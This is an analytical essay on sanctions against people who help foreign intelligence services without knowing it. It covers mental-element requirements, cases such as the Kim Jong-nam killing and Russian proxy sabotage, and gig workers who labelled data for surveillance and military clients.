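# Unwitting helpers and the knowledge requirement in sanctions on collaborators

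## Unwitting helpers and the laws against collaborators

A collaborator sanction is a criminal, civil or financial penalty for helping a hostile outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service. Most of these laws punish people who knew, or should have known, whom they were helping. They are poorly suited to unwitting helpers, meaning people who do not know who is behind the task, what the task is for, or what the act itself does.

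Jonathan Hall's *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2025) gives two examples of how someone might help a foreign intelligence service without realising it. Hall is the barrister whom the Home Secretary appointed to review Britain's laws against hostile activity by foreign states. In the first example, a foreign business contact asks a man in Britain to get hold of some binoculars for birdwatching near a military airfield. Buying binoculars and watching birds are both legal, but if the contact works for a foreign intelligence service, the man has helped to equip someone who wants to watch the airfield, and he may never realise it. In the second, someone asks discreetly for help in finding a flat for an embassy official. This would look like a favour to anyone who didn't know that ordinary diplomats have other ways of finding somewhere to live. A person who did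 know might suspect that the flat was meant as a safehouse, a property that an intelligence service uses for covert work.

Hall's cases are invented, but real ones are similar. Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026) concerns a firm called Foresight and Strategy, which sought research on Venezuela from a former American official. China is a close ally of Venezuela and had reason to want an informed view of what Washington would do there. Researchers identified the firm as a likely Chinese front from China-based domain registrations and from technical infrastructure it shared with other fake sites. Few people run such checks before accepting a writing commission.

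### Why outsiders need local help

The hirer is whoever sets the task, whether a state, a criminal group, a company or, lately, a piece of software. A hirer from outside the country often cannot do the work in person. Russia is one example. In a 2024 speech reported in the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that European countries had expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats since the invasion of Ukraine, and that the great majority were spies. Britain and its allies also refused diplomatic visas to people they took for Russian spies. Russia turned to proxies, the official word for people who carry out tasks on a state's behalf. In a speech a year later, reposted by the Hull & Humber Chamber of Commerce, McCallum said the Russian services were finding what help they could online. He pointed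 to six Bulgarians, convicts since May of that year, who had worked to Russian orders for money and the thrill of playing spies.

Like Russia, China recruits this way. In June 2026 the domestic intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued a joint notice about Chinese military intelligence, warning that Chinese services use professional networking sites and online job platforms to find people with access to privileged information (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat*, 2026).

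Using local helpers also distances a state from the act. The Home Office's *Proxies partner pack*, a 2026 briefing for organisations whose clients might attract recruiters, lists tasks as small as photographing a building or passing on information about a person. Helpers carry out these tasks "sometimes unknowingly", usually for money or under pressure. When the police catch a helper, the recruiter tends to disappear.

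The authorities can therefore often reach only the helper, because the hirer may be abroad, hidden, or a diplomat. As Hall notes, a host state can usually only expel an accredited diplomat, but his immunity does not cover the people who worked with him. This is a large part of the appeal of laws against collaborators.

### How the penalty is supposed to work

Britain's *National Security Act 2023* created several offences, including assisting a foreign intelligence service. According to Hall, the legislation was meant to make the country a hard place for hostile states to operate in, partly by raising the personal risk to foreign officers and their accomplices. Since 2026, the Home Secretary has also had the power to "designate" a body that engages in hostile state activity, and anyone who supports it, assists it or takes material benefits from it risks prosecution. The first three designations,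 in July, included Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and the volunteer corps of Russian military intelligence.

The Home Office's *Final stage impact assessment* (2026) sets out the case for the designation power. Officials expect publicity and prosecutions to deter some of those "tempted to work for or on behalf of designated groups", and guidance to make businesses more careful about whom they deal with. Help would then become scarcer or more expensive, and the hostile body could do less.

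Suppose, for illustration, that a job pays a woman £200 more than her afternoon is worth to her, that helping a foreign service carries a 5 per cent chance of conviction, and that avoiding the sentence is worth £100,000 to her. If she is sure that the job serves a foreign service, her expected loss is £5,000, and the hirer must raise the £200 above that figure or find somebody else. If she thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that the job serves a foreign service, her expected loss is £50 and she takes it.

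In symbols, and leaving conscience out of it, she accepts when

w > q × p × S

where w is the pay net of her time, q is her own estimate of the chance that the job serves a hostile outsider, p is the chance of conviction if it does, and S is what the penalty would cost her. On these numbers she refuses once her suspicion passes 4 per cent. If Parliament doubles the sentence, and she minds the longer one twice as much, she refuses at 2 per cent. So heavier penalties do have some effect on people who are slightly suspicious. But if q is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever Parliament does to S. A life sentence deters her no more than a parking fine would.

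Every collaborator sanction that works by fear assumes that the helper knows, or at least suspects, that there is something to be afraid of. The formula slightly overstates the sanction's deterrent effect because it treats p as fixed. Where a prosecutor must prove knowledge, a helper with only a faint suspicion is also harder to convict than one who was sure, and so has even less to fear.

The Home Office nearly concedes the point in its own assessment. Officials say that deterrence depends on public awareness, and admit that they will struggle to measure deterrence because "there is no clear way of recording an absence of activity". They also considered improving public communications without creating a new offence, but rejected this and other non-legislative options because they would rely on voluntary compliance. That objection is fair, but an unwitting helper faces a penalty without having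 been warned. Designation provides only part of the warning, since it identifies the bodies to fear but is of little use to a helper who has never heard the name of the one he is working for.

Firms have the same difficulty. A bank is a gatekeeper, a business that can refuse a service the hirer needs. But the Home Office thinks a bank would be unlikely to know from open sources whether a customer belonged to a designated body.

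Sanctions can be useful even when the helper was not afraid of them beforehand. An arrest takes a helper out of action, and a public trial can embarrass the state behind him. Hall adds that a more assertive law gives counter-intelligence officers new opportunities. But a court can convict a helper only if he had the state of mind the offence requires, so his knowledge matters again at trial.

### Cutouts and fragments

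One reason helpers may not know who hired them is the cutout, an intermediary who stands between hirer and helper so that neither can identify the other. The American *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a collection of official definitions, gives several for the term. The plainest is an intermediary who removes the need for direct contact between members of a clandestine organisation. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* gives a looser definition, an agent who works between a spymaster and subagents.

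A cutout may know whom he is working for. Thomas Pauken, an American who pleaded guilty in 2026 to working as an agent of China, knew that his contacts worked for the Chinese state, according to the US Justice Department. One of them, "Cathy", had him meet potential intelligence assets, give them laptops and phones, tell them what information she wanted and bring back their reports. He received at least $100,000. The Washington Times (2026) reported that court documents describe him as a cutout for spy recruits, though he fits the strict definition poorly because the devices let the recruits communicate with Cathy directly. A law that requires knowledge is easy to apply to Pauken, but it may be much harder to apply to someone further along such a chain who has dealt only with the go-between.

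The other feature is that the helper does one piece of a divided job and does not see the rest. *Espionage it still happens and it still matters*, from the British protective-security agency CPNI, compares this to a jigsaw, in which mundane details form a clear picture once somebody fits them together. Its example is a security officer who has no access to the most sensitive material but may still know patrol schedules and staff contact details. Hall gives a similar list of help that looks innocuous, including making an introduction at a party, renting a house and gathering published information. Each has an ordinary explanation, which is usually the true one. Letting agents, company secretaries and researchers with no connection to spying do the same things in their normal work.

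### Three kinds of ignorance

"Unwitting" covers more than one condition, and it helps to keep them apart. The entries in the *Counterintelligence Glossary*, several of which describe people whom American services use, differ in what the person may not know. In one, an unwitting person is unaware of government sponsorship. In another, the person may be unaware of the true nature of the activities. Under a separate entry, a courier "may or may not be aware" of what he carries.

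Ignorance of the hirer means not knowing whom the work serves. The man with the binoculars knows his business contact but not the service behind that contact. A helper can also be confidently wrong about the hirer, as in what Hall calls a false flag operation, where agents of a hostile state pretend to act for a friendlier one.

Ignorance of the purpose means not knowing what the task is for. The person who finds the flat may know that the client is a foreign embassy but not that the flat will be a safehouse.

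Ignorance of the act means not knowing what one is physically doing. For example, a courier might know the sender's name but wrongly believe that the sealed parcel he is delivering holds brochures.

A helper may have one or all of these, and how far the law can deter him varies accordingly. Somebody who takes money to set fire to a warehouse knows that arson is a crime, whoever is paying. The ordinary criminal law already gives him a reason to refuse, and if he doesn't know who hired him, he is unaware only of the extra penalty for a link to a foreign power. The courier with the sealed parcel has no such reason to refuse, and neither does a person paid to photograph a public building, if the fee and the building both seem ordinary.

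The remedies also differ. Publishing the names of hostile organizations does little for a helper who knows who the client is but misunderstands the job. A warning about suspicious kinds of task might alert that helper, but the courier would still not know what is in the parcel.

### The states of mind a law can require

Ignorance is also a matter of degree, and criminal law has a ladder of terms for the degrees. The mental element of an offence is the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove. From the most demanding rung to the least, the possibilities are these:

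1. Intent: the helper meant the act to assist the hostile outsider.
2. Knowledge: the helper was aware that the act would assist the outsider, whether or not he wanted it to.
3. Wilful blindness: the helper strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it, which courts treat as knowledge.
4. Constructive knowledge: the helper ought reasonably to have known, whether or not he did.
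5. Strict liability: the helper did the act, and the prosecutor need prove nothing about his mind.

Each step down in the knowledge requirement makes conviction easier and covers more people who didn't know they were helping, but it doesn't necessarily deter more people. Under strict liability, the woman with the £200 job is in legal danger even if she suspects nothing, but the danger can't change her decision unless she thinks of it. If she does, she may start refusing honest clients whose requests look the same, and the sanction would then discourage ordinary work as well as treachery.

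A statute can also require different degrees of knowledge about different facts. On Hall's reading of the British spying offence, a defendant need not know or even suspect that the information he obtained was protected, but he must have known, or ought to have known, that his purpose was prejudicial to the United Kingdom. Calling an offence one of "knowledge" therefore does not specify whether the helper must have known who hired him, the purpose or the nature of the act.

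### When the hirer is an AI agent

All of this assumes that the hirer, however well hidden, is human. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can now hire people too, and at least one marketplace, RentAHuman, advertises this. The person who takes the job may not know that software assigned it. He may also be unable to tell whether any human wanted it done, and possibly none did. The drafters of spying laws did not have this possibility in mind, and it is an open question whether a penalty for helping "a foreign power", or any other hostile outsider, means anything to someone in his position.

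### What a lawmaker has to work out

Anyone who drafts or judges a law against collaborators first needs to establish what the helpers of spies and saboteurs have actually known, and then what gig workers knew about their tasks and about who was hiring them. They can then choose a mental element. The law can require knowledge or intent, which exempts unwitting helpers, or it can also cover people who should have known, which risks punishing the merely naive. The second option requires a way to judge what a person could have inferred from one fragment of the operation. Lawmakers then need to consider how far the sanction hinders a hirer who can look for another helper. Where helpers lack the knowledge on which deterrence depends, somebody has to supply it, through warnings or through duties on platforms and other gatekeepers. Finally, lawmakers need to test the whole arrangement against a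 hirer that is an AI agent, and decide how much to expect from punishing helpers at all.

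## Finding out what the helpers of spies and saboteurs knew

There is no reliable count of how many people who helped spies and saboteurs knew what they were doing. The record consists of a few well-reported cases, some datasets of people whom the authorities identified, and many statements by security services. The individual cases show how hard it is to establish what a helper knew, and how often the question goes unanswered.

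### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing the nerve agent VX on his face in an airport terminal in Kuala Lumpur. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a television show. If that was true, they didn't know what act they were committing, because they didn't know what was on their hands. Four North Korean suspects fled the country the same morning, according to DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial*. The police held only the two women, and prosecutors charged both with murder, which carried a mandatory death sentence.

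In August 2018, at the end of the prosecution's evidence, Judge Azmi Ariffin ruled that there was a prima facie case against both women, as Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018) reported. A prima facie case is one strong enough to convict if the defence has no answer to it. According to Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018), he did not accept the prank story and inferred that the women and the four North Koreans had engaged in a "well-planned conspiracy". The Independent reported that one of his reasons was that the women had rushed to the toilets afterwards, which he had no doubt they did solely to get the poison off their hands. He said the onus was on them to explain their conduct. He also held that the prosecution had not proved a political assassination, so he inferred that the women knew what they were doing without making any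 finding on the motive for the killing.

The strength of the women's rush to the toilets as evidence depends on how unusual their hurry was, since someone who had just smeared something on a stranger's face for a joke would want to wash too. If, for illustration, nine in ten knowing poisoners and six in ten pranksters would go straight to a washroom, a judge who started at even odds should think it 60 per cent likely that the women knew, which is far from proof. If only one prankster in ten would go in such a desperate hurry, the same judge should reach 90 per cent. Nobody has good data on how people behave after a television prank.

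The women never had to give their explanation in court. Prosecutors dropped the case against Aisyah in March 2019, on the day the defence was due to open. DW noted that the evidence against her was weaker than the evidence against Huong, whom surveillance cameras had recorded washing her hands. The Christian Science Monitor's *Indonesian woman freed 2 years after killing* quotes Huong's lawyer, who thought the decision to drop the case unfair because the judge had found enough evidence to continue against both women.

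Prosecutors at first refused to drop the murder charge against Huong. On 1 April they offered her a lesser charge, "causing hurt by dangerous weapons", and she pleaded guilty, according to DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019). The new charge carried at most ten years in prison. The judge sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest, The Sun Daily's *Vietnamese woman jailed for causing hurt on Kim Chol* reported. BenarNews' *Malaysia* (2019) quotes him telling her that she was "a very lucky person". Her lawyers expected her to leave prison in early May.

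So no court gave a verdict on whether either woman believed she was taking part in a prank. Huong's plea doesn't settle the question, because causing hurt was far too minor a charge if she knew she was handling a nerve agent, and if she thought it was a joke, it is hard to see what hurt she meant to cause.

### Couriers and their parcels

Investigators cannot ask some helpers in Ukraine what they knew, because the helpers are dead. On 14 February 2025 a 42-year-old woman put a bag down beside a group of soldiers outside a café in Mykolaiv, and a bomb inside it killed her and three of the soldiers. New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* reports that her contact in Russian intelligence had told her she was delivering a large amount of money. Teenagers had built the bomb on instructions from Russian handlers and passed it to her, and the Russians set it off remotely.

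The magazine gives no source for what the contact told her. She had left her infant in a hostel nearby, which suggests that she expected to come back. It doesn't show that she believed what she was told about the money, because a woman who meant to leave a bomb and walk away would also have expected to come back. Russian media said instead that she was a grieving mother taking revenge on military recruiters for the loss of her only son, although the dead soldiers were deminers. In that version she knew what she was carrying, which suited the people who had sent her.

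Two attacks earlier that month leave more doubt about what the carriers knew. On 1 February a 21-year-old unemployed man carried an explosive device into an enlistment office in Rivne. His handlers watched through a livestream from his phone, then detonated the device and killed him. Four days later a man handed a package to soldiers at a recruitment centre in Kamianets-Podilskyi, and it exploded, killing him and injuring four others. New Lines Magazine doesn't report what either man thought he was carrying. Liubov Tsybulska, a Ukrainian expert on Russian hybrid warfare, told the magazine that the people Russia recruits don't know they are going to blow themselves up, but they could still know they are carrying a bomb.

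Russia recruited two boys in Ivano-Frankivsk, aged 15 and 17, through Telegram channels that offered easy money, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU and National Police establish*. The boys built two bombs in a flat rented with their handler's money. On 11 March 2025, they were carrying one to where they were supposed to leave it when the Russian service detonated it in their bag. The older boy died and the younger was badly hurt.

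The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia recruits Ukrainian teens for sabotage, Ukraine races to reach them* describes cases like this as ones of unwitting suicide bombers. The boys did not know that their handler meant the bomb to kill them, but they knew that they had made a bomb and were on their way to plant it, and their mistake about the handler's plans is no defence to that. The Security Service of Ukraine prepared a notice of suspicion against the survivor for illegally making explosives and for aiding a terrorist attack that caused a death. His friend was the only person who died. The offences carry up to life imprisonment. The investigators had not yet decided what to do about two 15-year-old girls who had been with the boys during the preparations, and that decision could depend heavily on what the girls understood.

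A helper who acts out of fear is also different from one who acts in ignorance. In Ternopil a 14-year-old girl refused a recruiter's offer, and Russian agents then hacked her phone and threatened to publish private photographs. She made a device and tried to leave it near a police station, where the security service detained her. She may have a claim to mercy or a defence of duress, but she wasn't tricked into helping.

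The Ukrainian figures count all these people together, so they don't show how many knew they were helping spies or saboteurs. The security service told the Financial Times in June 2025 that it had arrested more than 700 people for spying and sabotage of this kind in a year and a half. About a quarter were under 18, which would be roughly 175 minors. Tsybulska estimates that children were involved in nearly a fifth of several hundred incidents, but that is a share of incidents rather than of people arrested, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

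Vasyl Bohdan, the police official in charge of keeping young Ukrainians out of crime, comes closest to answering the question. He told The Kyiv Independent that most of the children don't grasp what is going on or how serious it is. He was speaking as the head of a campaign to warn them. His remark also combines two kinds of ignorance, since a boy may know that he is burning an army truck and have little idea how serious that is.

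Some of the teenagers thought they were playing a game or delivering harmless packages. Others worked out what was going on partway through, and their handlers then threatened to expose them as collaborators. A court would therefore have to ask what this second group knew on the day of each task.

Investigators, too, can fail to find out what a parcel contained. VSquare, an investigative outlet, traced a package from the 2024 plot to send incendiary devices through European courier networks. An ordinary courier company took it from Narva, in Estonia, to Riga. Nobody has identified the sender or established whether the package contained explosives at that stage, and the courier company had no way to tell either.

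### Who the client was

In most of the European cases, the helper knew what he was physically doing, but it is unclear whether he knew he was doing it for Russia.

*Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, by Bart Schuurman of Leiden University (2026), reports on 145 people involved in sabotage, arson and other disruptive activity. They were mostly men in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily over-represented. More than a third took part in several operations, and more than a quarter worked in several countries. An earlier version, *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025), covered 127 people and also found frequent reuse. These findings differ from the common picture, given by Euronews (2025), that foreign operators hire "low-level" agents for small sums and usually discard them after one job.

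Other signs suggest that reuse of recruits is common. War on the Rocks cites the red hands painted on the Holocaust memorial in Paris, a case in which the same recruits took part in more than one operation. An opinion piece in The Moscow Times, *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), argues that the attention to disposable agents hides those whom nobody has yet identified and who are moving on to harder tasks. If so, any dataset will understate the rate of reuse.

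Schuurman also used social network analysis, which maps people as points and their known contacts as lines to show how a network is structured. According to the abstract of *Russia's low-level agents*, the networks appear hierarchical and compartmentalised. Intelligence officers seem to work through handlers and intermediaries, with the agents at the bottom. A helper may therefore have dealt only with an intermediary, which makes it plausible that he didn't know who the client was. But Schuurman also found that Russian officers were careless about security, which sometimes exposed direct links between them and the agents. An agent in direct contact with an officer had a better chance of working out who the officer was.

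A map of a secret network shows only the contacts that somebody has discovered. A gap between two groups may mean that they were deliberately kept apart, or that the police never found a phone that linked them.

None of Schuurman's headline findings concerns how many agents knew. The closest figures come from a joint project of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC. Vlasenko (2025), in *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe*, summarises the project's first count, which found 110 completed or attempted acts of sabotage and 131 perpetrators between January 2022 and July 2025. The authorities foiled 21 of the 110. By February 2026, when ICCT published *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, the totals had reached 151 incidents and 172 people. About 95 per cent of the perpetrators had no formal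 tie to Russian intelligence, and nearly all acted at least partly for money.

The update sorts the perpetrators into types. One type is made up of 26 "believers", people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance, and all but one of them knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Another is made up of 25 young people, eleven of them under 18, whom recruiters lured under false pretences. These recruits often did not know who the true client was, but ICCT does not say how many were unaware.

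At least 25 of the 172 perpetrators knew, which is about 15 per cent. If the other 146 also knew, the share would be over 99 per cent. The 25 are a poor guide to the 146 because they openly supported the Kremlin, and such people are the most likely to have sought out Russian intelligence or recognised it.

Hans-Jakob Schindler, who heads another research group, the Counter Extremism Project, gives a somewhat different account in its *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025). He says that these agents have little understanding of Russian intelligence structures, and that recruiters find most of them on Russia-friendly Telegram channels, where they have already expressed pro-Russian views. The second claim is hard to reconcile with ICCT's 15 per cent, though ICCT counted only people whose stance it could clearly establish. Schindler's two observations are compatible, because somebody can have no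 idea which service is paying him, or how it is organised, and still have a good idea that the money comes from Russia. That much knowledge would probably be enough under most laws against helping a foreign power.

Other recruits were wrong about which side they were working for. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. Anyone who accepted would have been wrong about who was hiring him and why. But he would have known that the job was to attack somebody's home, so it is hard to see him as much of a victim.

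### What the job was for

There is less evidence on whether helpers knew the purpose of their tasks. The source that people cite is *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, published in January 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on a workshop in Warsaw with police, academics, policy experts and investigative journalists. One passage lists "Ukrainians unaware of the true nature of their tasks" among the kinds of people who have carried out sabotage, alongside minors recruited through gaming platforms, older men with Soviet military backgrounds, poor migrants and people with criminal connections. RUSI gives no number for these Ukrainians and cites no case.

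The finding had become "many of those recruited" by the time it reached 112.ua's *Russia recruits Ukrainians for sabotage in Europe*, which was passing on another outlet's account of a Sky News report. RUSI had found only that such people exist, but a legislator who relied on the press coverage would think it had also found something about how common they are.

Someone could plausibly carry out some of the tasks RUSI describes without knowing their purpose. Recruiters have offered $400 to install a camera, and investigators in Poland have found hidden cameras along supply lines for military and humanitarian aid. But people also install cameras for ordinary reasons. ICCT describes an even more innocuous task in Lithuania. A network directed by Russian military intelligence tried twice to burn equipment at a company supplying Ukraine, and it also sent a Cuban man to assess the damage. Looking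 at a building isn't a crime, and ICCT doesn't report what the man thought his visit was for.

Vandalism leaves less doubt about what the helpers knew. Two Moldovans admitted painting dozens of Stars of David around Paris at the "express demand" of a foreign handler, and more than a thousand Russian-linked bots then spread pictures of them online. The painters may not have known about the bots, but they knew they were painting the stars on other people's walls on a foreigner's instructions, which might have made them suspicious.

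In cases like these, we can often learn little from the penalty about what the helper knew. RUSI's participants said that courts tend to deal with low-level recruits only for the visible offence, such as arson or vandalism. A Lithuanian court convicted an 18-year-old of setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius. He had received a used car for it, but never got the €10,000 he was promised. A court can convict someone of arson if it finds that he meant to start the fire, without deciding whether he knew who wanted the fire or why. The judgment may therefore contain no finding on that knowledge, which a collaborator sanction depends on.

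### What the arrest records leave out

These datasets describe only people who have been identified, and most saboteurs may not be among them. ICCT records fifteen incidents in Germany over four years, while German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and seldom found out who was responsible. Publication is also slow. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its update, 29 dated from before the summer of 2025.

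It isn't obvious which way this distorts the picture. Helpers who know they are working for Russia have more reason to plan an escape, which would make them harder to catch. About half of the perpetrators ICCT studied had travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards. But an unwitting helper who photographs a depot and sends off the pictures may never come to anyone's attention, because there is no fire for the police to investigate and he doesn't know there is anything to report.

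Another source of evidence is what the accused say they knew. Huong and Aisyah faced a mandatory death sentence, and saying they thought they were on a prank show was one of the few defences that could save them. This is a reason to discount what they said, but it isn't evidence that they lied, because a woman who really had been fooled would have said the same thing. The incentive to claim ignorance is weaker when the charge is less serious, but it rarely disappears, and some defendants may also claim it because they would rather be thought fools than traitors.

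Security services also have an interest in the answer, because a fire that Russia ordered is more serious than one a bored teenager started and justifies a larger response. Estimates vary accordingly. For 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted 34 incidents of arson or serious sabotage. Czech officials attributed 100 attacks in Europe to Russia that year and suspected it of another 500. Some of the gap arises because they counted different things. RUSI also notes that countries on NATO's eastern edge blame Russia more quickly and openly than many in western Europe, so one country might count a fire that another would leave out.

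The services also have reasons to describe helpers in different ways. In its statement on Ivano-Frankivsk, the Security Service of Ukraine called the two boys the enemy's accomplices, then warned the public that Russia uses people as unwitting agents and gets rid of them afterward. The first description supports a prosecution, while the second is meant to deter potential recruits. Both can be true of the boys in different respects, but a researcher recording whether the boys knew what they were doing would get a different answer depending on the description used.

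### Telling a dupe from a knowing helper

Without a confession, investigators have to infer knowledge from what a helper did and what he received. Some signs are better than others.

The obvious evidence to check first is the helper's pay. If it was far above the going rate for the visible task, he had a reason to ask what else he was being paid for. RUSI's figures range from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for serious offences such as murder. But a low fee doesn't show innocence. One participant in the Warsaw workshop said that recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they pay in western Europe, and the travelling saboteurs described by ICCT mostly got a few hundred euros. The method of payment can reveal more than the amount. A Canadian teenager who did reconnaissance in Poland earned about $600 in Bitcoin and had to travel from Denmark to Poland to turn it into cash.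 Few honest employers pay that way, although a teenager might not know this.

Secrecy is evidence of a helper's guilt only if the helper was the one being secretive. A hirer who uses false names and intermediaries is hiding from the helper too, so a dupe will have met the same secrecy as an accomplice. By contrast, the security service says the boys in Ivano-Frankivsk worked in a rented flat to avoid notice, and people don't usually do that for a delivery job.

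A helper who has done several jobs for a stranger has had more time to think and has seen more of the pattern than someone on his first. ICCT found that recruiters often began with simple, badly paid tasks and raised both the difficulty and the money. Bohdan describes the same progression among Ukrainian teenagers, from photographing a building or posting cards to arson. But four harmless-looking errands might only convince a helper that the client is harmless, so a prosecutor who treats the number of jobs as proof of knowledge will sometimes be wrong. A change in the kind of job is better evidence. So is a handler's threat to expose the helper as a collaborator, because the helper learns from it that he is one.

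Roughly nine in ten of the perpetrators ICCT studied acted with at least one other person, so there is often a witness to what the helper was told. That witness usually faces charges too and may want to shift the blame.

Messages are probably the best evidence, since the helper wrote and read them before he had a reason to lie to the police. They can show what the handler said the job was, whether the helper asked questions, and what he did with the answers. They can also mislead, because handlers lie in them and two people who both know the truth can agree to write as if they didn't. Still, some written evidence is hard to explain away. In a vandalism case described by RUSI, investigators found that the perpetrator had written a social media post before the attack, presenting the damage as a sign of public anger at the municipality's support for Ukraine. The post shows that he knew what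 the damage was for, whether or not he knew who was paying him.

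## Finding out what gig workers knew, and who was hiring them

Gig workers often know very little about their clients, even when nobody has lied to them. Jonathan Zittrain, then a law professor at Oxford, wrote an early account of the problem in *Ubiquitous Human Computing* (2008). He discussed sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where clients split large jobs into tiny tasks that can pay as little as a cent. Someone who joins a tobacco company knows what it sells and can decide whether to work there, but Zittrain pointed out that people who do isolated tasks may never get the chance to make that judgment. For example, one task at the time was to outline the pavement at bus stops in photographs of city streets, which either a charity for blind people or a police force might want done.

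Some of the people in Zittrain's essay didn't know they were working. Spammers built websites that offered free pornography to anyone who solved a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The puzzle came from another site where the spammer wanted to post, and the visitor's answer let the spammer in.

A year later, in *Work the new digital sweatshops*, Zittrain (2009) imagined Iran's leaders paying crowdworkers to compare photographs of demonstrators with the faces of the country's 72 million citizens. He put the price at $17,000 per protester, or about one cent for every 42 faces. The law professor Eric Goldman heard Zittrain speak on the subject and found a Marxist undercurrent in the talk, but his *Zittrain on the Dark Sides of Crowdsourcing* called the warning about bad actors such as repressive governments the talk's strongest point.

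Something close to this has since happened in Russia. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) found that Toloka, a gig platform owned by the Dutch arm of the Russian technology company Yandex, had hosted tasks from NTechLab and Tevian. Both firms supply software to Moscow's street surveillance system, and the European Union put sanctions on them in July 2023 for their part in repressing protesters. Workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh had done tasks for one or the other. One task paid 50 cents for five photographs of the worker's own face. In a newsletter, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) described another task, drawing boxes around the human bodies in a security-camera picture of a girls' dance class.

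These workers helped to train software that identifies protesters, rather than identifying any themselves. That is worse for the protesters, because the firms don't have to pay for the labour again each time somebody demonstrates.

Toloka workers could often see which company had requested a task, but they were told little about what it was for. Seeing the name NTechLab wouldn't have helped a worker who had never heard of the company. A worker in India, whom the Bureau of Investigative Journalism calls Santosh, was worried when he learned what his tasks might have contributed to. A prosecutor could use his task page to show that he had seen the client's name, and after July 2023 he could have found that name on a sanctions list, but the page wouldn't show that he had any reason to look.

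### Labelling images and sound for the military

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to help Air Force analysts sort through thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. Google was building the software, which first had to learn to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. In October 2017 Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, a company later renamed Figure Eight, for crowdworkers to label, according to emails obtained by The Intercept (2019). Zittrain had cited CrowdFlower in his 2009 column as one of the benefits of online piecework, because it was sending tasks to refugees in Kenya.

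Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the people labelling the images did not know they were working for Google or for the military. He said clients could choose whether to identify themselves and mostly stayed anonymous. A former worker told The Intercept that the platform usually gave some reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product, but did not say which company would receive the data. A reason like that would also have been true of Maven. Figure Eight supplied similar labelling for driverless cars too, so a worker who had seen many such tasks had no particular cause to think of drones.

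This is better evidence of ignorance than anything the helpers of saboteurs have said in their own defence, because it comes from the firm that ran the platform and concerns what the page displayed. The page didn't show the name, so a worker couldn't have read it there, although he could still have guessed.

After Google's own employees found out about the contract, several resigned, others protested openly, and Google announced that it would not renew it. Pleskow said he was unaware of any discontent among the crowdworkers. They may not have minded, or they may never have learned that they had worked on Maven.

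The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports on Appen, an Australian company that held $17 million in American military contracts between 2005 and 2020. One of its workers, Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and worked from a refugee camp in Kenya, transcribing Somali recordings. The platform hid even the project manager's name. He and his friends asked one another why anyone would want a recording of a public meeting typed out, but they never found an answer. The reporters could not link his transcriptions to a military contract, so the headline is stronger than the evidence about any one worker.

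Asking his superiors would have done Ismail little good. A former employee who managed teams of Somali workers said he had only a limited idea of what the data was for. One project made him feel "part of a war somewhere", and he couldn't get further answers about it. A law that requires helpers to make enquiries has to allow for workplaces where the managers don't know either. Workers may not be free to ask elsewhere, since platforms often make them sign agreements not to discuss the work, according to Tech Policy Press.

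Occasionally workers can tell something about the client from the task itself. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, describes labelling satellite and aerial pictures on Mechanical Turk for a client called GeoHIVE. For several years she looked for nesting cranes, whales and tortoises, and enjoyed it. Then the instructions changed to marking border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks in a desert. She did a few, at 25 to 65 cents a set, and stopped because she thought the data would be used to catch people. She looked into GeoHIVE only after that, and found that its owner, Maxar, had contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. She still doesn't know where her labels went.

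### What Premise told its contributors

Premise Data, a San Francisco company, pays people through a phone app to photograph shops, report prices and answer surveys. In June 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that it also worked for the American military. Law in Action's *How to Spy on Your Own Country for $1.25 per day* excerpts the story at length. By 2019 Premise said it had 600,000 contributors in 43 countries, including Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. It had received at least $5 million for military projects since 2017. About half its clients were private businesses, and the app did not tell contributors which client had ordered a task.

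In a 2019 pitch to an American special operations task force in Afghanistan, Premise proposed uses that included mapping mosques, banks and internet cafes, with tasks designed to "safeguard true intent". In another document, the company suggested that errands such as counting bus stops could get contributors to move around while their phones collected data in the background. A contributor on such an errand would think he was counting bus stops, and would not know that he was collecting other data or who the client was. According to Gizmodo's summary, Premise told the Journal that it had discussed such operations only hypothetically and that they did not reflect the service it gave military clients.

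The company also objected to the word "unwitting". In a statement, Premise (2021) said it tells contributors at the outset that it will pay for their data, own it and sell it. It added that market research firms seldom name the final customer because doing so could bias the results. Premise's privacy policy disclosed that some clients might be governments.

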